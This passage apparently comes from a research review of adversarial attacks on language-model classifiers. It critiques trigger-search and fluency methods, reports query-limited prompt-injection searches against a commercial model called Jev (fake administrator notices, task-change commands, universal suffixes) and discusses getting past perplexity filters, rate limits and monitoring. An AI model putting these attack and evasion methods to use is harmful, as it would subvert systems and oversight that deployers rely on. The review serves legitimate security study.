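The developers also tried the triggers on classifiers built from another model, BERT-large, where the term lowers success in some settings and raises it in others. With three tokens on the short film reviews, success falls from 64.3% at $\alpha=0$ to 44.4% at $\alpha=0.01$. With seven tokens, it rises from 42.7% at $\alpha=0$ to 62.4% at $\alpha=0.005$, then falls to 41.8% at $\alpha=0.01$. The table averages the BERT-large results over all six datasets, with five positive weights at each length.

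| Trigger length | Success, $\alpha=0$ | Average of the positive weights | Best positive weight for each dataset | Positive settings above the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 60.8% | 40.8% | 48.0% | 1 of 30 |
| 5 tokens | 44.9% | 49.0% | 56.7% | 21 of 30 |
| 7 tokens | 49.1% | 54.6% | 63.1% | 21 of 30 |

The claim that some weight always beats the baseline fails on five of the six datasets for three-token triggers. It holds on all six for five- and seven-token triggers, but this is weaker evidence than it seems.

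### Tuning the weight is also a search

If $\alpha$ had no effect and success varied only by chance between runs, the best of five positive settings would still beat a single baseline run five times out of six. Selection alone could also explain the size of the gain. In the table, choosing the best weight for each dataset adds between 7 and 9 points to the average. The best of five draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so a run-to-run standard deviation of 7 points would produce a gain of about 8 points.

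The individual results look noisy. On news topics with seven-token triggers, success is 68.9% at $\alpha=0.001$, 36.5% at 0.005, 48.9% at 0.01 and 67.4% at 0.05. It's hard to see why a real effect of fluency would cut success by nearly half and then let it recover as $\alpha$ rises.

The baseline seems to have had fewer runs. LinkPrompt reports one result for $\alpha=0$ at each length, and the three- and five-token triggers it lists for AToP are identical to ones that Xu and colleagues had already published. It therefore appears to have reused the old triggers for the baseline, while its own method had five attempts at each length to find good ones.

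Selection doesn't explain the whole improvement, because at five and seven tokens even the average across positive weights beats the baseline, by 4 and 6 points. But the six datasets aren't independent tests, because the same set of universal triggers is used on all of them. One unlucky set of baseline triggers could lower the baseline's scores on all six datasets, and one lucky set could explain the 20-point lead at three tokens.

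Choosing a separate weight for each dataset also requires querying the classifiers, which this attack isn't supposed to need. A fairer experiment would run the search the same number of times with and without the probability term, use the public model to choose one trigger set from each group of runs, and only then test both sets on the classifiers.

The closest recent example of such a control comes from harmless prompt optimisation. *TextReg* (2026) adds regularisation to a program that rewrites prompts to make a language model more accurate, aiming to keep the prompts useful on unfamiliar data. A full run made 174 calls to the model that criticises and revises the prompt, while two rival optimisers made 84. *TextReg* also reran both rivals with 180 calls, keeping the best of several attempts. One improved substantially and the other improved on only one task, but neither matched the regularised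 program. The regularisation therefore seems to have helped beyond the effect of the extra calls. No comparable experiment appears to exist for the fluency term in trigger attacks.

### Natural triggers from a text generator

Song and colleagues instead restricted the search to phrases that a text generator can produce. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. The search changes those numbers in the direction that raises the victim classifier's loss, but keeps them within a fixed distance of their starting values because the text deteriorates further out. It makes 1,000 updates from each of 256 starting points.

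The program uses GPT-2, a language model from 2019, only after the search has produced 256 finished triggers. It scores each trigger by adding the victim's accuracy to 0.05 times the trigger's average GPT-2 loss per token, then keeps the trigger with the lowest score. The results are for eight-word triggers against an LSTM that classifies film reviews.

| Selection | Accuracy, positive reviews | GPT-2 loss | Accuracy, negative reviews | GPT-2 loss |
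|---|---|---|---|---|
| By accuracy alone | 26.84% | 8.80 | 7.68% | 8.88 |
| By accuracy and GPT-2 loss | 26.95% | 6.85 | 8.55% | 6.65 |

The reranking made the typical token seven to nine times as probable and weakened the attack by less than one point. It needed no extra queries to the victim, because the program had already scored every candidate.

Fluency came with so little loss of attack success because the two were almost unrelated among the candidates. Across the 256 triggers for negative reviews, the correlation between the victim's accuracy and GPT-2 loss was −0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero for that many triggers. This does not establish Song and colleagues' conclusion that there is no inherent trade-off, because every candidate came from the same generator, which excluded gibberish from the start. Wallace and colleagues' search, which could combine words freely,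 cut accuracy to 15.5% on positive reviews and 2.9% on negative ones. Its results didn't change when Song and colleagues gave it 256 starts as well.

Their random baselines are a cleaner test of how much fluency weakens an attack. One draws 256 random word sequences and keeps the most damaging, and the other does the same with 256 random phrases from the generator. The table shows the victim's accuracy on negative reviews.

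| Trigger length | Best of 256 random word sequences | Best of 256 generator phrases | Gradient search over generator phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 words | 32.8% | 66.8% | 20.0% |
| 5 words | 23.9% | 43.8% | 17.1% |
| 8 words | 20.1% | 39.7% | 8.6% |

With the same number of candidates, restricting the attack to phrases from the generator makes it 20 to 34 points less effective. On positive reviews the drop is only 2 to 5 points, and on SNLI the restriction sometimes helps and sometimes hurts.

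The last column compares methods with unequal search budgets. Song and colleagues call the comparison fair because each method picks its final trigger from 256 candidates, but the gradient search first updates each of its candidates 1,000 times, for a total of 256,000 updates that the random search doesn't make. A random search with a similar amount of computation might have closed some of the gap.

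### A loss weighted by perplexity

Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, put perplexity into the objective during the search. They maximise

$$\text{classifier loss}-0.00005\times\text{perplexity}+5$$

and allow only three-word triggers that match common grammatical patterns, such as adverb, adjective, noun. The constant 5 has no effect on which trigger wins. The penalty has little effect either unless a trigger is wildly improbable, because it uses raw perplexity where the other attacks use logarithms. Going from a perplexity of 200 to 2,000 costs a trigger only 0.09, while a perplexity of 100,000 costs it 5.

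The table gives the victim's accuracy on film reviews with the trigger added.

| Search | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random candidates, grammar filter | 22.7% | 34.8% |
| Random candidates, grammar filter, perplexity penalty | 9.0% | 27.1% |
| Gradient-guided, grammar filter, perplexity penalty | 4% | 12.1% |
| Gradient-guided, neither | 8.6% | 9.3% |

Adding the penalty to the random search appears to make the attack much stronger, which is surprising because the penalty constrains the attacker's choices. The ablation gives only one figure per setting, with no spread between runs, so different random candidates could easily account for the improvement. For the gradient-guided search, the ablation omits the most important setting, which is the search with the grammar filter but without the penalty. The full method, which has both, did better than a search with neither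 on positive reviews and worse on negative ones.

The triggers also contain strongly emotional words, which Wallace and colleagues had excluded, so some of the reviews may really have changed sentiment.

### Probable words can still change the answer

A fluency term doesn't protect against this problem. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, attacked a classifier that decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. They searched for single words to put in front of claims. For claims that the evidence supports, the words most likely to produce "refutes" were often negations. These reduced the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.94 to 0.06. Average perplexity rose only from 12.2 to 12.4, so a perplexity term would have done little to exclude them.

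Atanasova and colleagues instead added an objective that rewards triggers for preserving the claim's meaning, as judged by a separate model. The F1 score for these claims rose to 0.70, so the attack was far weaker. Over all classes, F1 was 0.87 without triggers, 0.60 with the original search and 0.76 with the added objective. Negations fell from 8 of the 18 top triggers to 1. Much of the original attack's apparent success probably came from changing the correct answer, which would make the lower success rate more accurate.

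They then had GPT-2 write complete claims that contained at least one trigger word. When the triggers came from the meaning-preserving search, annotators rated the claims as slightly more coherent (4.63 against 4.33), and the classifier's F1 score was higher (0.64 against 0.53). A claim written around a trigger word reads better than an existing claim with the word added, but the attacker needs a new claim for every piece of evidence and so loses some of the convenience of a universal trigger.

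### Do fluent triggers get past filters and readers?

LinkPrompt's developers tested their triggers against a perplexity filter similar to that of Xu and colleagues. For each length they used two sets of LinkPrompt triggers, one stronger and one weaker. These are the success rates on short film reviews:

| Triggers | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| AToP, 5 tokens | 62.6% | 41.6% |
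| LinkPrompt, 5 tokens, stronger set | 99.8% | 46.1% |
| LinkPrompt, 5 tokens, weaker set | 51.0% | 63.5% |
| AToP, 7 tokens | 87.9% | 39.2% |
| LinkPrompt, 7 tokens, stronger set | 74.0% | 58.1% |
| LinkPrompt, 7 tokens, weaker set | 51.2% | 68.2% |

The fluent triggers kept more of their success after filtering in most cases, but the strongest set lost 54 points, more than either AToP set. The rise for the weaker sets is suspicious because the filter also deleted useful words from ordinary reviews and lowered the classifier's accuracy by 9.8 points. Some of the errors after filtering would therefore have happened without any trigger. The experiment should have included a control with filtered, trigger-free texts so that these errors could be subtracted.

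The filter may have been badly tuned. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a filter based on the same language model reduced the success rate of five-token triggers to 14.4%, with a quarter of that loss in accuracy. The results therefore show that fluent triggers can get past one filter, but not that they would get past a well-tuned one.

The best evidence on how natural these triggers seem to human readers comes from Song and colleagues, who collected five judgements on each of 450 pairs of triggers. Raters found the generator's trigger more natural 78% of the time and the unrestricted one 11% of the time, and were otherwise unsure. When the triggers appeared in front of real texts, the figures were 61% and 22%. When raters judged texts one at a time, they called 44% of the generator's texts natural, compared with 23% for the unrestricted attack and 83% for real text. The fluent triggers were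 clearly harder to notice, but about half of the judgements still called them unnatural.

LinkPrompt reports that ChatGPT preferred texts with its triggers to texts with AToP's in 52% to 93% of comparisons, depending on the dataset and trigger length. However, the prompt always put the AToP text first, so any tendency of ChatGPT to favour the second option would have inflated the result. The paper acknowledges that human evaluations still found its triggers lacking in naturalness.

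## Query-limited tests of a commercial decision model

A trigger's odd appearance matters less when no person reads the text. Software often acts directly on output from Jev, the typed decision model described earlier, for example to route an email or filter a post. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes Jev's maker, TypeSafe AI, as a San Francisco company founded in 2024. A week after the launch, Constantin's *TypeSafe Jev* (2026) reported that Vercel, a web hosting company, had never seen developers adopt a model so quickly. Two research groups have since attacked Jev under fixed query limits and counted the queries their successful attacks needed.

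### Thousands of queries for a few cents

*Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) lists the model's price as $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output, and its response time as 70 to 500 milliseconds. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, 47,183 queries about emails cost $2.48, or about 19,000 queries per dollar. At the list price, that is about 1,250 tokens per query. The longest email had only 349 tokens, so most of the cost probably came from the four questions attached to each email.

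With six to eight requests running in parallel, Jev answered about 65,000 queries an hour. At that rate, a search of 2,000 queries on one email takes about two minutes and costs about $0.10. Almost anyone with access to Jev can therefore use query budgets that look large in benchmarks of BERT classifiers.

### Fixed injections fail, but a search succeeds

Liu and colleagues first tried prompt injections, which are instructions planted in the text that a model processes. They wrote the injections in advance and didn't adapt them to Jev's answers. Some told the model to output the wrong label or ignore its earlier instructions, and others imitated a finished answer in Jev's own format. Jev had to decide whether an email mentioned a machine learning course. No injection flipped Jev's decision in any of the 10,240 paired tests, which compared its decisions with and without the injection.

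That total counts each injected email two or three times under each of four questions, so it covers only about 960 different injected emails. If those were independent, zero flips would mean the true flip rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The uncertainty is larger because many of the emails share the same 40 originals. Five of the injections were also tested on documents from 11 other datasets and failed in all 1,620 combinations of injection and document, which is better evidence that the result isn't limited to the emails.

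The evolutionary search starts from a short text and appends edited versions of it to the document as suffixes. Each round makes 64 new suffixes from the 16 best so far, using better-ranked ones more often. The edits replace, insert, delete or swap a few words, or combine two suffixes. Each new suffix is tested with one query, so a budget of 2,000 queries allows only about 31 rounds.

To rank the suffixes, the search compares four quantities in order and moves to the next only if there is a tie:

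$$K(x)=\big(\mathbf{1}[f(x)>0.5],\; f(x)-0.0025\,|x|,\; \bar f_o(x),\; -|x|\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability of the wrong answer when suffix $x$ is added, $|x|$ is the suffix's length in tokens, and $\bar f_o(x)$ is the average wrong-answer probability for the other three questions in the request. The table ranks four invented suffixes.

| Suffix | Probability of wrong answer | Tokens | Flips the answer | Probability minus length penalty | Rank |
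|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 32 | yes | 0.43 | 1 |
| B | 0.49 | 4 | no | 0.48 | 2 |
| C | 0.42 | 8 | no | 0.40 | 3 |
| D | 0.45 | 28 | no | 0.38 | 4 |

Suffix A ranks first despite its length because it flips the answer. Suffix C ranks above D, even though D has the higher probability, because D is 20 tokens longer.

Across nine datasets, the search changed Jev's answers on 58 of 180 documents (32%) within 2,000 queries. The test included only documents that Jev had answered correctly before the search, with a probability of at least 0.8.

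Successful searches took a median of 1,380 queries. If every search had stopped there, the success rate would have been about 16%, so the last 620 queries doubled it. With blind sampling, successes come fastest at the start, so the first 69% of the queries should produce at least 69% of the successes. In this attack, they produced half. The search apparently needs about 20 rounds to accumulate enough useful edits, and many of the failed searches may have been close to succeeding when they ran out of queries. The success curves were still rising at the limit, so 32% is a lower bound on this attack's success rate.

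### Feedback and the starting text

Liu and colleagues ran three versions of the search on three long emails, with 1,500 queries each. The full evolutionary search flipped the model's decision on one email after 1,089 queries and raised the probability of a wrong answer to 0.48 on the other two. Hill climbing, which keeps only the single best suffix, flipped the decision on the same email after 964 queries but reached only 0.25 and 0.26 on the others. Random editing without feedback never raised the probability above 0.07.

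This is one of the few comparisons of guided and unguided search on the same model with equal budgets. It supports the idea that feedback matters, but the unguided version always edited the original starting text, while the other two built on earlier edits. The unguided search therefore stayed closer to that text, which may explain some of the gap. Three emails are also too few to show whether keeping 16 suffixes works better than keeping one.

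The starting text had a large effect. Searches succeeded in one of eight attempts when they began with a direct command, and in four of eight when they began with a claim about the correct answer. Liu and colleagues then wrote new starting texts that resembled the successful suffixes. All three searches from one of these texts flipped the model's decision, after 193, 257 and 513 queries.

Liu and colleagues used that text to start every search on the nine datasets. On its own, it did not change the model's decision on any held-out test document, but it gave the searches a head start that the 2,000-query budget does not count. As with the trained policies of reinforcement learning, an attacker starting from scratch would need extra queries to learn what they already knew.

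### Checking that a flip is real

Jev's answers vary, so when a new best suffix crosses 0.5, the program queries it three more times to guard against false flips. It accepts the suffix only if at least two of the three answers are wrong. It then deletes unnecessary words and repeats the check on the shortened suffix.

This check removes most of the clear false flips but lets many borderline ones through. The candidate in the earlier noise example, with a true probability of 0.45, would pass it 1.7% of the time, compared with about 8% for a single query. A suffix with a true probability of 0.49 would pass about a third of the time.

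Ten fresh queries per accepted suffix give a rough estimate of how many flips are repeatable. Of the 58 flips, 50 appeared in at least six of the ten answers, and counting only these lowers the success rate from 32% to 28%. Which figure to use depends on whether a text that misleads Jev about half the time should count as a success.

Noise may also misdirect the search before any flip occurs. Suffixes B and D in the table differ by 0.04, about one standard deviation. The algorithm queries only new suffixes in each round, so a suffix with one lucky reading can stay among the 16 best for many rounds. Querying those 16 again would take a quarter more queries per round and might make the ranking more reliable, but Liu and colleagues don't test this.

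### One universal search or many separate ones

The universal search tests each of up to 5,000 candidates on ten documents, so it can use up to 50,000 queries. The nine universal searches tested 33,227 candidates with about 332,000 queries and cost $27. The 180 separate searches could use at most 360,000 queries and cost $25. These similar costs confirm that each universal candidate took ten queries, because with one query per candidate the universal searches would have cost about a tenth as much.

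The resulting suffixes flipped the model's decision on 114 (43%) of 264 documents that were not used in the search. A neutral note of similar form flipped none.

| Dataset | Separate searches, documents flipped | Universal search, queries | Universal suffix, unseen documents flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question types | 65% | 20,030 | 57% |
| AG News | 30% | 50,000 | 10% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 5% | 32,170 | 63% |
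| Yahoo questions | 45% | 37,450 | 33% |
| Patent abstracts | 30% | 34,770 | 67% |
| Research abstracts | 40% | 50,000 | 10% |
| Newsgroup posts | 55% | 29,690 | 42% |
| Court decisions | 15% | 30,340 | 57% |
| Full research papers | 5% | 47,820 | 50% |

For an attacker with ten documents, searching separately for each one takes up to 20,000 queries and flips about three of them, while a universal search takes up to 50,000 queries and flips about four. The universal search needs fewer queries per flipped document once the attacker has about 19 documents. With 1,000 documents, it needs about 116 queries per flip, compared with 6,200 for separate searches.

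On four of the nine datasets, a universal suffix did better than suffixes made for individual documents, though it would normally be expected to do worse. This happened because the separate searches stopped early. Both kinds of search allow the same suffixes, so a separate search could have found any universal suffix that flips its document. On the encyclopedia entries, one universal suffix flipped 63% of the unseen documents, while separate searches found a working suffix for only 5% of their targets. The 5% figure therefore reflects the search more than Jev's robustness.

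On AG News, the universal search used all 50,000 queries and found a suffix that flipped 10% of the unseen texts. The suffix found on full research papers flipped at least 90% of the AG News texts without any search on that dataset, and did equally well on four others. It was short enough for the AG News search and contained none of the excluded words, so that search could have found it, but 50,000 queries weren't enough. Transfer was usually much weaker, averaging 18% over the 72 pairs of datasets.

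Most of the searches also stopped before using their full budget. The program ends a universal search once the average probability of the wrong answer passes 0.5 and repeat queries confirm the result. At that point, one would expect roughly half of the documents to flip. The seven suffixes that reached this level flipped 53% of their unseen documents, and the two that didn't reach it flipped 10%. Continuing past the threshold might have produced stronger suffixes, so 43% may not be the limit of universal attacks on Jev.

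Liu and colleagues optimised nine suffixes against Jev's yes-or-no probability, and five of them misled it only in that format. On those five datasets, the suffixes flipped none of the answers for the 150 unseen documents when the same question asked for a choice between two named options. On the other four, they also flipped 13% to 46% of the choice answers. A separate search against the choice format found suffixes with success rates of 30% to 83% on three datasets. A developer could ask in both formats and compare the answers, but this wouldn't always expose an attack. On the question-type dataset, the suffix found for the choice format flipped 83% of the choice answers and 80% of the yes-or-no answers.

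### JevAdvBench: one proposal or a full search

The other study, *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), allows much longer and more varied attack texts. Its benchmark has 862 questions and twelve kinds of attack. According to Liu and colleagues, the first version, from September 2026, tested only single fixed edits. A later version added the adaptive search.

For most of the attacks, a language model writes up to 24 candidates per round. It receives the question, the correct answer and, after the first round, earlier candidates' scores. The program queries Jev once for each candidate. It stops when Jev's answer is wrong by a margin of at least 0.1 or when the query limit doesn't allow another round.

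To measure the effect of searching, Hu and colleagues sampled 465 combinations of question and attack. The first proposal alone flipped 13.1% of the correct decisions. The search flipped 29.0% within the first 24 queries, about one round, and 43.2% in full.

The full search has three advantages over a single proposal:

- it makes more attempts
- it keeps the candidate that worked best on Jev
- it tells the language model which earlier candidates did well.

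The experiment changes all three together, so the gain of 30 points can't be credited to feedback alone. In the first round, the language model has no earlier scores to learn from, so for most attacks the rise from 13.1% to 29.0% comes from trying several candidates and keeping the best. The remaining 14 points reflect both feedback and further attempts. Separating those two effects would require a run with the same number of candidates in which the language model never sees the scores.

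Extra attempts helped far less than they would if proposals were independent and every decision were equally easy to flip. With a 13.1% chance per proposal, 24 proposals would then succeed 97% of the time. The observed rate of 29.0% suggests that the combinations differ greatly in difficulty, as in the mixture models of the sampling theory, or that the language model's 24 proposals resemble each other.

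The table gives the results for the whole benchmark. The last column includes only successful searches.

| Attack | Query limit | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character edits | 1,024 | 24.1% | 578 |
| Synonyms | 256 | 9.1% | 109 |
| Paraphrase of one passage | 64 | 8.0% | 18 |
| Irrelevant background | 96 | 67.4% | 24 |
| Another person's opinion | 96 | 57.5% | 24 |
| Flawed argument | 96 | 77.2% | 24 |
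| Command to change the task | 96 | 92.0% | 24 |
| Fake administrator notice | 96 | 86.1% | 24 |
| Command in an option's description | 96 | 21.1% | 20 |
| New order of options | 128 | 2.4% | 24 |
| New order of evidence | 128 | 72.0% | 107 |
| Almost-correct extra options | 64 | 8.3% | 8 |

Many of the medians are 24 partly because the program queries the whole round before checking whether to stop, so a search whose first candidate works still uses up to 24 queries. Character edits are the only attack here that needs hundreds of queries, and a higher limit would probably raise their success rate. The result for the order of evidence comes from only 25 questions.

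The kind of text that an attack allows matters more here than the number of queries. A flawed argument usually succeeds within one round, while character edits fail on three-quarters of the decisions even with a query limit more than ten times as high. At least one attack succeeds on 91.5% of the questions. The twelve query limits add up to 2,240, close to the 2,000 queries that Liu and colleagues allow for one document. Their success rate was 32%, but they allowed only suffixes of up to 32 tokens, whereas the arguments and commands inserted in JevAdvBench are 30 to 180 words long.

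### Noise and changed answers in JevAdvBench

Hu and colleagues submit each finished attack three more times and count it as a success only if at least two answers are wrong. These queries aren't used to choose the text, so one lucky result during the search isn't enough to count as a success. The search also requires a margin of 0.1, which keeps it from stopping at a borderline label change.

To estimate how often Jev errs without an attack, it was asked again, without changes, questions that it had answered correctly. It got 4 of 2,388 wrong, or 0.17%. This error rate is far below every success rate in the table, but it was measured on texts about which Jev is usually confident. Attacked texts often lie close to the threshold, where small variations change the answer much more often. The three fresh queries therefore protect better against false flips than the comparison with 0.17% does.

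A larger uncertainty is whether the edit changes the correct answer. The suffixes used by Liu and colleagues are unlikely to do so because they can't mention the subject of the question, but an inserted argument or background passage may contain a relevant fact that changes it. Hu and colleagues therefore had language models review the altered texts in JevAdvBench, and kept 5,586 of 7,802.

The review lowers the success rate of the almost-correct options from 38.4% to 8.3%, and that of synonyms from 27.5% to 9.1%. Over all attacks, the rate falls from 55.1% to 46.3% if the rejected texts are left out of the total, and to 32.3% if they are counted as failures.

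The evidence that the review is accurate is rather weak. Hu and colleagues compared it with 52 labels and found 65% to 75% agreement, depending on the stage. The labels came from another language model, and Hu and colleagues had also used them to adjust the review's instructions, so even this agreement may be too favourable. However, the strictest stage examined only texts that had misled at least one model, so unsuccessful attacks that changed the correct answer could remain in the total and lower the success rate.

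### Why the studies disagree about injections

Liu and colleagues found that injections never flipped Jev's answer, while Hu and colleagues report that commands to change the task succeeded 92.0% of the time. Search accounts for much of this gap, because the 92.0% comes from choosing among as many as 96 candidates. With one proposal, the injections in JevAdvBench succeeded about 25% of the time, and the difference between that rate and zero remains to be explained.

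The wording of the attacks probably explains much of this. Liu and colleagues mostly used short, general templates that could fit any document. The language model in JevAdvBench wrote a new text for each question, often with an invented change to the rules for answering it, and could place the text next to the most relevant passage.

The questions also differ. Liu and colleagues asked mainly about plain facts, such as whether an email mentions a course, and on the other datasets they attacked only confident answers. JevAdvBench covers 71 scenarios, such as customer support and content moderation, and requires only that Jev answer correctly before the attack, so some of those decisions presumably started closer to the threshold.

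The email experiments offer weak evidence that the two sets of results are compatible. Direct claims, forged answers and repeated commands changed the average probability of the correct answer by at most 0.004. An argument that the course was only an administrative placeholder lowered it by 0.09, and a false correction from the sender lowered it by 0.06. Neither drop was large enough to flip a confident answer, but both were in the direction expected from the success of flawed arguments in JevAdvBench.

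Both groups tested Jev 1.13, so the model version is unlikely to explain their different results. Neither group tried the other's texts on its own questions, which would be the simplest way to separate the effect of the wording from that of the task. The application also matters. *« Sous le capot, ce sont des LLM »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that the security company HiddenLayer used a single advertising banner to divert a web-browsing agent that relied on Jev.

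### Rate limits, monitoring and later versions

Neither paper mentions a rate limit or a blocked account, and any limits in place at the time allowed enough queries for both studies. Liu and colleagues reached Jev through OpenRouter, which sells access to models from many companies, and received answers to all but ten of their 47,183 email queries. Hu and colleagues used TypeSafe's own interface and sent more than a million queries during their searches, 62% of them for character edits.

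A strict query limit would slow these attacks. At one query per second, a search on one document takes 33 minutes and a universal search takes up to 14 hours. At 1,000 queries per day, the single-document search takes two days and the universal search up to 50. An attacker with several accounts could divide the queries among them.

Monitoring might be more effective, because a universal search sends the same ten documents up to 5,000 times each and changes only the ending, which should be easy to find in a log. Monitoring has to catch the attacker during the search, because each later attack is a single ordinary-looking request about a new document.

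Query limits set by an individual application offer less protection. An attacker can search from a separate Jev account using a similar question, or reuse a suffix found on a different task. Texts found on Jev also flipped 34.0% to 51.7% of the correct decisions of eight open decision models without further search. Searching on an open model and using the resulting texts against Jev would avoid Jev's query limits. According to Liu and colleagues, another group has already attacked Jev by searching on a local model, though with texts that could change the correct answer.

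Liu and colleagues sent TypeSafe their suffixes and the recorded responses before publication, but do not mention a reply. Human Coders News' *TypeSafe AI publie Jev 1.14 avec images, type box et contexte long* (2026) covered the preview of the next version on 16 October. In its announcement, *Jev*, TypeSafe AI promises small improvements in most areas and does not mention adversarial text. It also introduces an option for customers to let the company use their queries to look for weaknesses in the model. This could help the company notice attacks, but the company does not describe it as a security measure.

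Neither group repeated its experiments on version 1.14, so success rates may differ there. Applications can stay on version 1.13 for some time, since TypeSafe AI intends to give 60 days' warning before retiring it. A suffix that works on version 1.13 should remain useful to an attacker for at least that long.
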